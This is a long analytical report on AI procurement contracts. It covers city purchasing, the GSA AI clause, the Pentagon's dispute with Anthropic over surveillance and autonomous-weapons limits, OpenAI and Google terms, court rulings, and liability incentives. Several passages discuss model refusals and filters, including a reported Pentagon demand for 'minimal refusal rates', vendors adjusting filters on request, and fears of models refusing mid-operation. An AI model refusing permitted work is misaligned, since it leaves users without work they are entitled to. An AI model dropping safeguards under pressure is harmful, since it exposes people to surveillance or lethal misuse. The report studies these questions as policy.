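AI vendors differ much more in what they promise about the product. About five in six do not warrant that it works as their documentation describes. Vendors argue that they cannot give rigid warranties on a system with probabilistic output. That might excuse a triage vendor from guaranteeing every rating, but it is a poor reason not to promise to obey the law.

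Mack does not say how many AI contracts the comparison covers or how TermScout chose them, and does not separate vendors' standard forms from negotiated contracts. Mack is also TermScout's chief executive, and the company sells certification as a remedy for one-sided contracts. Differences of six or seven points may mean nothing, but the gaps of 25 points or more on data rights, indemnities and documentation are harder to dismiss, unless the sample was very small.

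### Why buyers accept weak terms

Many public buyers never negotiate the terms of their AI contracts. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Cities usually require competing bids only for purchases above a certain price. Below that price, employees in some cities can buy an AI subscription with a government payment card and accept the vendor's terms of use unchanged. One IT director complained of knowing little about what departments bought this way.

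Cities also acquire AI in other ways that can bypass negotiation. They can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has signed, often without renegotiating its terms. They can also accept AI as a gift. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how Palantir gave the New Orleans police department predictive policing software. Because no money changed hands, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, and key officials and council members did not know about it. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already has under contract, and several employees told the researchers that they had struggled to switch these features off.

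Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI by these routes. Nineteen interviews cannot establish what share they account for, and the sample leaned towards large cities, which probably have more staff to control purchasing than small ones. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, counts based on formal contracts make public buyers look better protected than they are, because they omit tools bought with a card, which have no negotiated provisions.

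Federal agencies sign formal contracts, but often on the vendor's terms. Many buy from the Schedules, catalogues of pre-negotiated contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for the whole government. These contracts typically include the vendors' standard commercial licences, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

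Buyers who do negotiate may not know what to ask for. One city's procurement specialist admitted not really knowing what the risks of AI were. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers. A privacy specialist knew to ask vendors for performance figures, but had nobody who could judge whether the figures were good. Vendors measured performance on their own private datasets, so cities could not compare products.

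The cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Once the system had begun to do harm, three of the employees regretted terms they had agreed to. One city that could not reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Other vendors refused when cities asked for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group, which would reveal a triage tool's error on older women. Vendors often cited intellectual property. One vendor told a city official that basic performance information was "proprietary", and the official, whose city required an AI review before any purchase, did not buy. In other cities the reviewers could not block purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. The researchers interviewed only city staff, so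 the vendors' accounts are missing.

Weak terms have at least two causes that better drafting would not remove. A model clause doesn't help when an employee pays by card, and it helps little when the police department can ignore the reviewer.

### Templates and minimum requirements

Cities have tried to pool their knowledge through the GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023 and which now has more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies. The coalition publishes a fact sheet of questions for vendors and an addendum that a city can attach to its contracts. The addendum requires the vendor to plan for incidents, fix them, and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied intended to pick the items that mattered most to them.

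San José also reviews AI requests separately. Its privacy office approves low-risk requests quickly. For a high-risk system, it conducts an impact assessment, requires the vendor to complete the fact sheet, and follows up with testing and monitoring. A city that reviews every tool this way, including free ones, can catch tools that would never reach a contract negotiation. Kim and Kesari also propose shorter contracts that a state renews only if the system has passed its tests, which would give the state some bargaining power again every few years.

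In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies 120 days to produce certification requirements for companies seeking state AI contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. Such requirements leave individual buyers with less to negotiate, because a vendor that refuses to meet the minimum cannot bid.

The European Union has model clauses for AI contracts to go with its AI Act, in versions for different levels of risk. Kim and Kesari recommend them to US states as a "proven" template, but that word seems too strong because they cite no case in which the clauses changed what a supplier did. Matching the terms to the risk is still sensible, since a hospital needs stronger rights over a triage assistant than over a program that drafts its newsletter.

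### The GSA clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA) has far more bargaining power than a city. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in March 2026, is a draft clause for federal AI contracts that would override any conflicting terms of the seller or of the companies behind it. Agencies would be able to test the system they were using at any time, with tests they would not have to show the seller, and suspend it over performance problems. Before replacing a model, the seller would have to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor.

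A hospital with these rights could rerun its chest-pain cases on the new model while the old one was still working. A separate duty to report changes would help the hospital less. The seller had seven days to report a change that made the system notably more biased, less truthful or less safe, but the seven days began only when somebody identified the change. A company that sees only averages might never identify it.

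Besides protecting the buyer from a bad product, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had objected to such a condition in its dispute with the Pentagon. The draft also said that vendors would not have to retrain their models. A vendor could therefore have removed a filter that blocked certain requests, but it is unclear what it should have done about refusals the model had learned in training.

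Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* illustrates the problem for smaller sellers with the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for its model provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it had clicked to accept that provider's standard terms and could not negotiate them.

After industry pushback, GSA published a revised clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision replaced the "any lawful" licence with one limited to the purposes and scope of each contract. Sellers also no longer had to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The revision covered only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GSA changed several terms again in the final version, published at the end of September.

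| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems it covers | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data, except incidental uses and common commercial products | Products with a language model as a material feature that process government data, including office tools |
| Companies behind the seller | Seller answers for their compliance | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data; seller remains responsible |
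| Suspension by the government | Until the seller fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Seller's liability for removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not list a return of the broad licence among the main changes after June. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into the regulation. The clause took effect on October 19 (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*), and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule contracts on November 6 (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). A formal rule, with another round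 of public comment, is still to come.

The 200-person company is somewhat better off under the final clause. It has to use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors and to document that it did so. But a model provider that processes an agency's prompts handles government data, so the company still has to get that provider to accept the duties. It may succeed where a single hospital would fail, because every other seller to the government will ask the same provider for the same thing. Zava, a technology blogger, suggests that private customers copy the clause's combination of advance notice, early access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs, though they cannot count on GSA's bargaining power.

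The EU's clauses vary with risk, whereas GSA's clause depends on the type of technology and whose data it processes. GSA's clause therefore gives an agency much the same rights over a tool that summarises memos as over one that helps decide benefit claims. The March draft would have covered a fraud detector like MiDAS if a federal agency had bought it, but the final clause would not, because MiDAS was not a language model.

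The final clause also leaves the government considerable discretion over the model's behaviour. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and earlier drafts of the clause wrote those principles into the contract. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who thought the requirement technically and contractually unworkable and was therefore relieved that most of this language had gone. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could not confidently interpret. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, considered the final text much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thought an official could still use it to "force the hand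 of a vendor". An agency can now suspend a model at any time, so a vendor that depends on federal sales might change the model's answers before receiving a formal order.

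## What did the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies show about contractual limits?

When Anthropic would not delete two prohibitions from its terms in early 2026, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) went much further than suspending a model. The lawsuits and contract papers that followed probably make this the best-documented attempt by an AI developer to limit how a powerful customer uses its model.

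### From prototype agreements to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the department signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of these documents, which The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to advise the department on AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises with its staff, and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, the department could brief them on its operations. This gave the four developers much closer contact with their customer than the triage model's developer has with a hospital, but briefings don't show a developer what soldiers type into a model.

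Anthropic was already more involved in defence work than its rivals. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

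The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into general policy. In his AI strategy memo, he gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services, and told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reads this wording as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a filter that blocks a lawful request limits the military as a contract clause would.

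Anthropic argued for the autonomous weapons exception on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough for a use where mistakes could kill people. It wanted the surveillance exception because it was concerned that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which makes "lawful" a weak limit. For example, a law that lets an agency buy location records may have seemed tolerable when analysts could read only a few of them, but a model can read them all.

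On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that, together, the threats implied that Claude both endangered national security and was essential to it.

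Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

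Anthropic's prototype agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the designation and the bans could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about being associated with the company. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its power over Anthropic's other customers rather than from the contract.

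### Three sets of terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes only extracts from the contract. Google later reached a similar agreement for classified networks. According to press reports, that agreement gives Google no veto over lawful uses and requires the company to adjust its filters when the government asks.

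| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, published extracts | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Uses that Anthropic's policy allows | All lawful purposes | Lawful uses, with no veto for Google |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Full terms not public |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or department policy requires human control | Full terms not public |
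| Filters and monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them on request |
| Developer's view of use | None directly | Some, through the cloud and cleared staff | Not public |

Anthropic's prohibitions applied whether or not a use was legal. If Congress had legalised a mass surveillance programme, the Pentagon would still have needed another company's model to run it. But someone would have had to decide when surveillance becomes "mass", and the two sides might well have disagreed.

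OpenAI listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language is narrower. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so on a plain reading it could narrow the prohibition by changing that policy.

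OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date, January 2023, for one directive on autonomous weapons, but none for "Department policy" or the "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence work. The unpublished part may settle the point, but Tillipman notes that outsiders cannot assess how the freeze works without the full agreement.

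OpenAI relies more on how it deploys its models. It supplies them only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its signal, but a smaller one for a weapon with a good data link, which could in principle take instructions from a data centre.

The Intercept found a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 amendment, with all of its text redacted. The documents released on Google and xAI had no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so this is only weak evidence that their agreements lack one.

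### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

OpenAI changed its surveillance terms over a weekend. Altman announced the new wording on March 2, after employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position and many users had joined a boycott. The new terms provide that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody shall intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

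Tillipman objects that the word "intentionally" may make compliance depend on how the department describes a task, regardless of what the task does to people. Suppose an analyst buys a year of phone-location records from Chicago and asks the model to find one foreign agent. The model does this by reconstructing the movements of 20,000 residents, nearly all of them American. The department could argue that it was looking for a foreigner and did not intentionally monitor any American, even though there would now be a file on all 20,000 residents.

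Tillipman suggests two ways to close this gap. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include incidental results that the user should have foreseen. Or the department could adopt procedures that treat any such result as a regulated event, requiring an analyst who ends up with a file on Americans to report or delete it, for example. She warns that without one of these, the qualifier may nullify the prohibition.

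The other phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", has two possible meanings. It may stress that the ban is in line with the law, in which case the ban applies to the Chicago search even if buying the records was legal. Or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids, in which case the search can go ahead. Tillipman favours the second reading because the rest of OpenAI's agreement also defines its limits by reference to existing law.

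OpenAI has a better argument from the text than she allows. The second sentence expressly mentions bought data, and that mention would add very little if the ban covered only illegal surveillance. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, so a court might well decide that the clause prohibits more than the statutes do.

It might not get the chance in time, though. The government would interpret the clause first and act on its interpretation. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees usually has to keep performing and seek a remedy later, normally money. The July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the main federal purchasing rules, in which disputes follow the procedure the parties wrote down. OpenAI has not disclosed which kind it signed. It points out that it could terminate the contract if the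 department broke the terms, but by then the analyst would have had the file for months.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's safety stack, the filters and monitors it runs around the model, may act faster than a court. But the company also agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes", and the published extracts do not settle whether the filter or that agreement prevails if a filter blocks a lawful use.

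OpenAI would probably point to its claim of "full discretion" over the safety stack. It could also cite the permission clause, which requires lawful use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department would reply that those protocols are its own, and that Hegseth's memo rejects models with such constraints. Google's reported terms avoid the problem by requiring Google to change the filter.

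In the short run the filter prevails, because it takes effect before anyone can argue about it. The government, rather than the company, would then have to complain, which reverses the usual position. But the government has ways to press a complaint that other customers lack, as Anthropic discovered. Altman seems to understand this. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. OpenAI would then keep its discretion only as long as the department preferred its models to that competitor's.

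OpenAI appears to have kept more practical power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic, which the government punished for supposedly wanting that power. By its own description, OpenAI runs its model in the cloud and can update the filters while the military is using it. Lin later found that Anthropic could not reach a deployed Claude model at all. OpenAI's description is hard to reconcile with Tillipman's view that the government accepted the company's structure because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling a model during an operation.

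The department also seems to have tried to settle the matter by changing how the model behaves. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, labelled P00003, that the government released in the same lawsuit. Under it, OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI appeared to agree to P00003 in a separate document signed on February 6.

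OpenAI denies ever accepting this language. It says that the department proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract leaves it out. A department spokesman said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

There are reasons to doubt that the document was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was labeled "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and eventually said that it was not final. Neither side produced the correct version. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but its text is redacted.

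By OpenAI's own account, the department asked for minimal refusals, but it is unproven whether it got them. Both denials are specific enough that the actual contract could prove them false, which makes them somewhat more credible.

It is also unclear how much the phrase would have changed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes it to mean little or no safeguards. But a military customer might want fewer refusals without wanting to eliminate them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. People who study dangerous diseases ask many questions that a filter built for the general public should block, and a military customer has even more such questions.

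### Claude in Maven

Anthropic could not check whether the department complied with its terms. Lin described the company's usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The installed model stays the same unless Anthropic supplies a new one, which the department tests first.

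Claude's most consequential military use was in Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, which runs on classified networks. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the campaign. The Post also reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. Ending the contract, a vendor's last remedy, might therefore not have been available to Anthropic.

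The dependence also slowed the government down. In early March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal from all its systems within 180 days, or by early September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on September 11 officials were still moving classified work to other models and hoped to finish by October. A court order had suspended one of the two designations in late March, which may explain part of the delay. Even so, the department needed more than six months to remove Claude with several other suppliers ready.

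On the first day of the war, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, when asked about the strike, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cited press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November.

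Even if Claude proposed the school as a target, the department may not have broken Anthropic's terms. The company objected to lethal autonomous warfare, but a person apparently approved this strike. Its two exceptions would therefore have done little to prevent the danger officials described, that people approve the software's suggestions without checking them properly.

A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask. During an earlier operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software company that supports the department about the use of Claude. The records do not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, ethics or something else. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still listed the questioning among his reasons for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Other vendors have probably noticed and may ask fewer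 questions.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. In Lin's court in San Francisco, it challenged Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation made under a 2010 defence procurement law. It challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

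Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

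The statute posed a separate problem for the designation because it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no technical means of doing so, and the government did not dispute it. The government argued instead that a new model might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, and thought a reply would readily have cleared up the misunderstanding.

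Her ruling did not require the department to accept Anthropic's restrictions. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the department could still choose another vendor by lawful means. Under this ruling, a developer can refuse and publicly criticise a military customer's terms without being blacklisted, but it cannot stop the customer from giving the same work to a competitor.

The D.C. Circuit, however, ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters' *US appeals court upholds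 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It considered the secretary responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different decisions. The government made this point before the appeals ruling, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The 2018 designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removed the other designation, as well as the government-wide ban and the boycott of Anthropic by defence contractors.

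The two courts also considered different failures. Lin dealt mainly with a vendor interfering with a running system, which Anthropic cannot do. Katsas was concerned about a model stopping by itself, which can happen without an outside signal because a model carries the refusals it learned in training wherever it runs. This is a reasonable worry for a commander, but it applies to every developer's models, and perhaps most of all to a product with live filters around it.

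Anthropic stood apart because the government did not trust it. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this distrust, combined with unpredictable technology, could be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A vendor that has announced which uses it opposes is arguably more likely to have trained its model to refuse them. But by that reasoning, openness about limits is evidence of risk, and a vendor with the same limits would be safer keeping quiet about them.

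On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

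### Who should set the limits?

Suppliers often refuse to sell products for particular uses without trying to control their customers' operations. A crane manufacturer, for example, may refuse to certify its crane for lifting people. Anthropic similarly described its exception for autonomous weapons as a judgement about what Claude can do reliably, which it knows more about than any customer. It also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth told Amodei that there were many others. Without a right to refuse, a developer that thinks its model will kill the wrong people has to sell it anyway. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes any American company to punishment for turning down a Pentagon demand.

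The comparison with the crane works less well for surveillance. Anthropic had some worries about reliability there, but it mainly objected that the law allows too much, which is a political judgement that voters did not choose Amodei to make.

The government argues that elected officials answer for how the country fights, under laws that elected legislators passed, and that a soldier needs to know beforehand what a system will do. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but no commander would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an attack. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank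 close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Khlaaf, who is no ally of the administration, is also troubled that private companies are making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but it does not explain why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's order required. It also depends on "lawful" being a real constraint. In secret operations, the department that wants to act is often the only body that decides whether the action is legal.

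Tillipman thinks neither side should settle the question. She calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" because private agreements between the government and individual vendors now contain rules on surveillance and lethal force that used to be left to legislation. These agreements bind only their signatories, the public sees extracts at most, and the parties can rewrite them over a weekend. The companies' own policies are no more durable. OpenAI's terms banned military use until about two years ago, and Google dropped a similar ban the following year.

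A statute would apply to every vendor, so the department could not escape a limit by switching from Anthropic to xAI. It would remain in force after a contract ended, and changing it would take a public vote in Congress. Congress may do nothing, or may pass weaker limits than Anthropic asked for. Enforcing a statute would also require someone to see how the military uses a model, which was Anthropic's problem with Maven. But Congress can require the department to keep records and show them to inspectors with security clearance, whereas Anthropic could only ask questions, which the department held against the company.

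## When does an operator gain from using AI safely?

A precaution costs an operator money, whether the operator takes it voluntarily or because a statute or contract requires it, but it also makes the operator less likely to have to pay for harm. However, operators often pay for only part of the harm their AI systems do, and the rest falls on insurers or on people who are never compensated. A precaution can therefore be well worth its cost to society as a whole but not to the operator.

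Suppose the triage hospital could test every new version of the model on its own past cases, and have a doctor check the results for each group of patients, for $200,000 a year. Without the tests, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a bad update slips through and ten people with heart attacks wait too long, at a loss of $2 million each. The tests cut that chance to 1 per cent. (These figures, like the others in this example, are only illustrative.) The hospital gains from testing if

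c < (q0 − q1) × d × s × H

Here c is the cost of the precaution, q0 and q1 are the chances of harm without it and with it, and H is the size of the harm, $20 million. The chance that someone holds the hospital responsible is d. Some families will never learn that software rated their relative as non-urgent, so let d be 0.5. If held responsible, the hospital itself bears a share s of the loss. Its insurer pays 60 per cent of any award, so s is 0.4.

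The tests would cost the hospital $200,000 a year and prevent $800,000 of expected harm. But they would save the hospital only $160,000, so it skips them. Of the other $640,000 in expected harm, the insurer covers $240,000. Patients and their families bear the remaining $400,000, because nobody holds the hospital responsible for it.

| Situation | d | s | Yearly value of the tests to the hospital | Does it test? |
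|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | $160,000 | No |
| Families can trace more of the harm | 0.8 | 0.4 | $256,000 | Yes |
| The insurer pays a smaller share | 0.5 | 0.8 | $320,000 | Yes |
| Hardly anyone records the AI's part in the harm | 0.1 | 0.4 | $32,000 | No |

The tests are equally good in all four rows. Better logs, a duty to report incidents, or liability rules that make a patient's case easier to prove could raise d.

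The formula leaves out some motives. If the hospital also lost $5 million in business from the scandal each time someone held it responsible, the tests would be worth another $100,000 and the hospital would run them. Its doctors presumably care about their patients too. On the other hand, the hospital needs to know q0 and q1 to use the formula, and it may have to run the tests to find out whether they are worth running.

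### What a liability cap does

The integrator could run the same tests. If its contract caps its liability to the hospital at $10,000, cutting the chance of a claim by four percentage points saves it at most $400 a year on average, even if the hospital proves every case. That saving alone might justify a few hours of an engineer's time.

Suppliers can reasonably reply that a customer who understands the product and bears the loss can demand a safer one and pay for it. The hospital would pay up to $160,000 for the tests, so if the integrator can run them for $100,000, the two can agree on a price in between. The tests then happen despite the cap, and the cap only determines which of the two companies carries the risk. The hospital may prefer a low cap if it gets a cheaper subscription in return.

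This works only if the customer is informed, and some of the city officials whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed were not. It also fails for harm to outsiders, even when the customer is fully informed. If the tests cost $200,000, the hospital will not pay enough for them, because it and the integrator together stand to lose only $160,000. Removing the cap would not help, because any payment from the integrator to the hospital would only shift the loss between them. The patients would gain most from the tests, but they have no part in the negotiation, and someone in an ambulance with chest pain cannot choose a hospital by how it tests its software.

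### Firms that cannot pay

Even uncapped liability has little effect on a firm with no money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Suppose the integrator has assets of $3 million and no insurance, and would certainly be liable for the whole $20 million. It can lose only its $3 million, so the tests save it 4 per cent of that, or $120,000. This is less than they cost, so it skips them. Testing would pay only if the integrator had more than $5 million.

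That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. A firm that tests is then not liable, so testing saves it 5 per cent of its assets instead of 4 and is worthwhile if those assets exceed $4 million. Shavell proves that, in general, a negligence rule leads some firms to take care when strict liability would not, but has no such effect on the poorest.

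Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause may also take on work they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A small software company makes a similar choice when it moves from scheduling appointments to assessing patients' chest pain.

Lawmakers could require such companies to hold a minimum level of assets. But Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can keep out firms that should be allowed into the market, since a firm may be able to cover the average cost of its accidents but not the cost of the worst one. Lawmakers could also make a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one, which reduces risk to the extent that the richer company can control what the poorer one does. A developer could probably influence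 an integrator's testing more easily than a hospital could.

### Work that nobody measures

A firm with plenty of money may still spend it on the wrong precautions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. They give the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In their model, the best contract can be a flat wage, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

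Suppose the integrator owes the hospital a refund whenever average accuracy falls below 95 per cent. If older women with chest pain are 2 per cent of arrivals, an update that gets a quarter of them wrong lowers the average by only half a point. The integrator's engineers would raise the average more by working on sprained ankles, which are common. A larger refund would make this worse by increasing the reward for improving the average.

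Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways around the problem. An employer can use rules instead of rewards, because restrictions on what people may do work even when nobody can measure how well they do the rest of their job. The hospital could forbid any new version from going live until someone had tested it on the chest-pain cases. An employer can also separate jobs, so that people whose work is easy to measure are not responsible for work that is hard to measure. If a manager's bonus depends on waiting times, somebody else should decide whether the assistant is safe enough to keep using.

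### Enforcing the rules against paying customers

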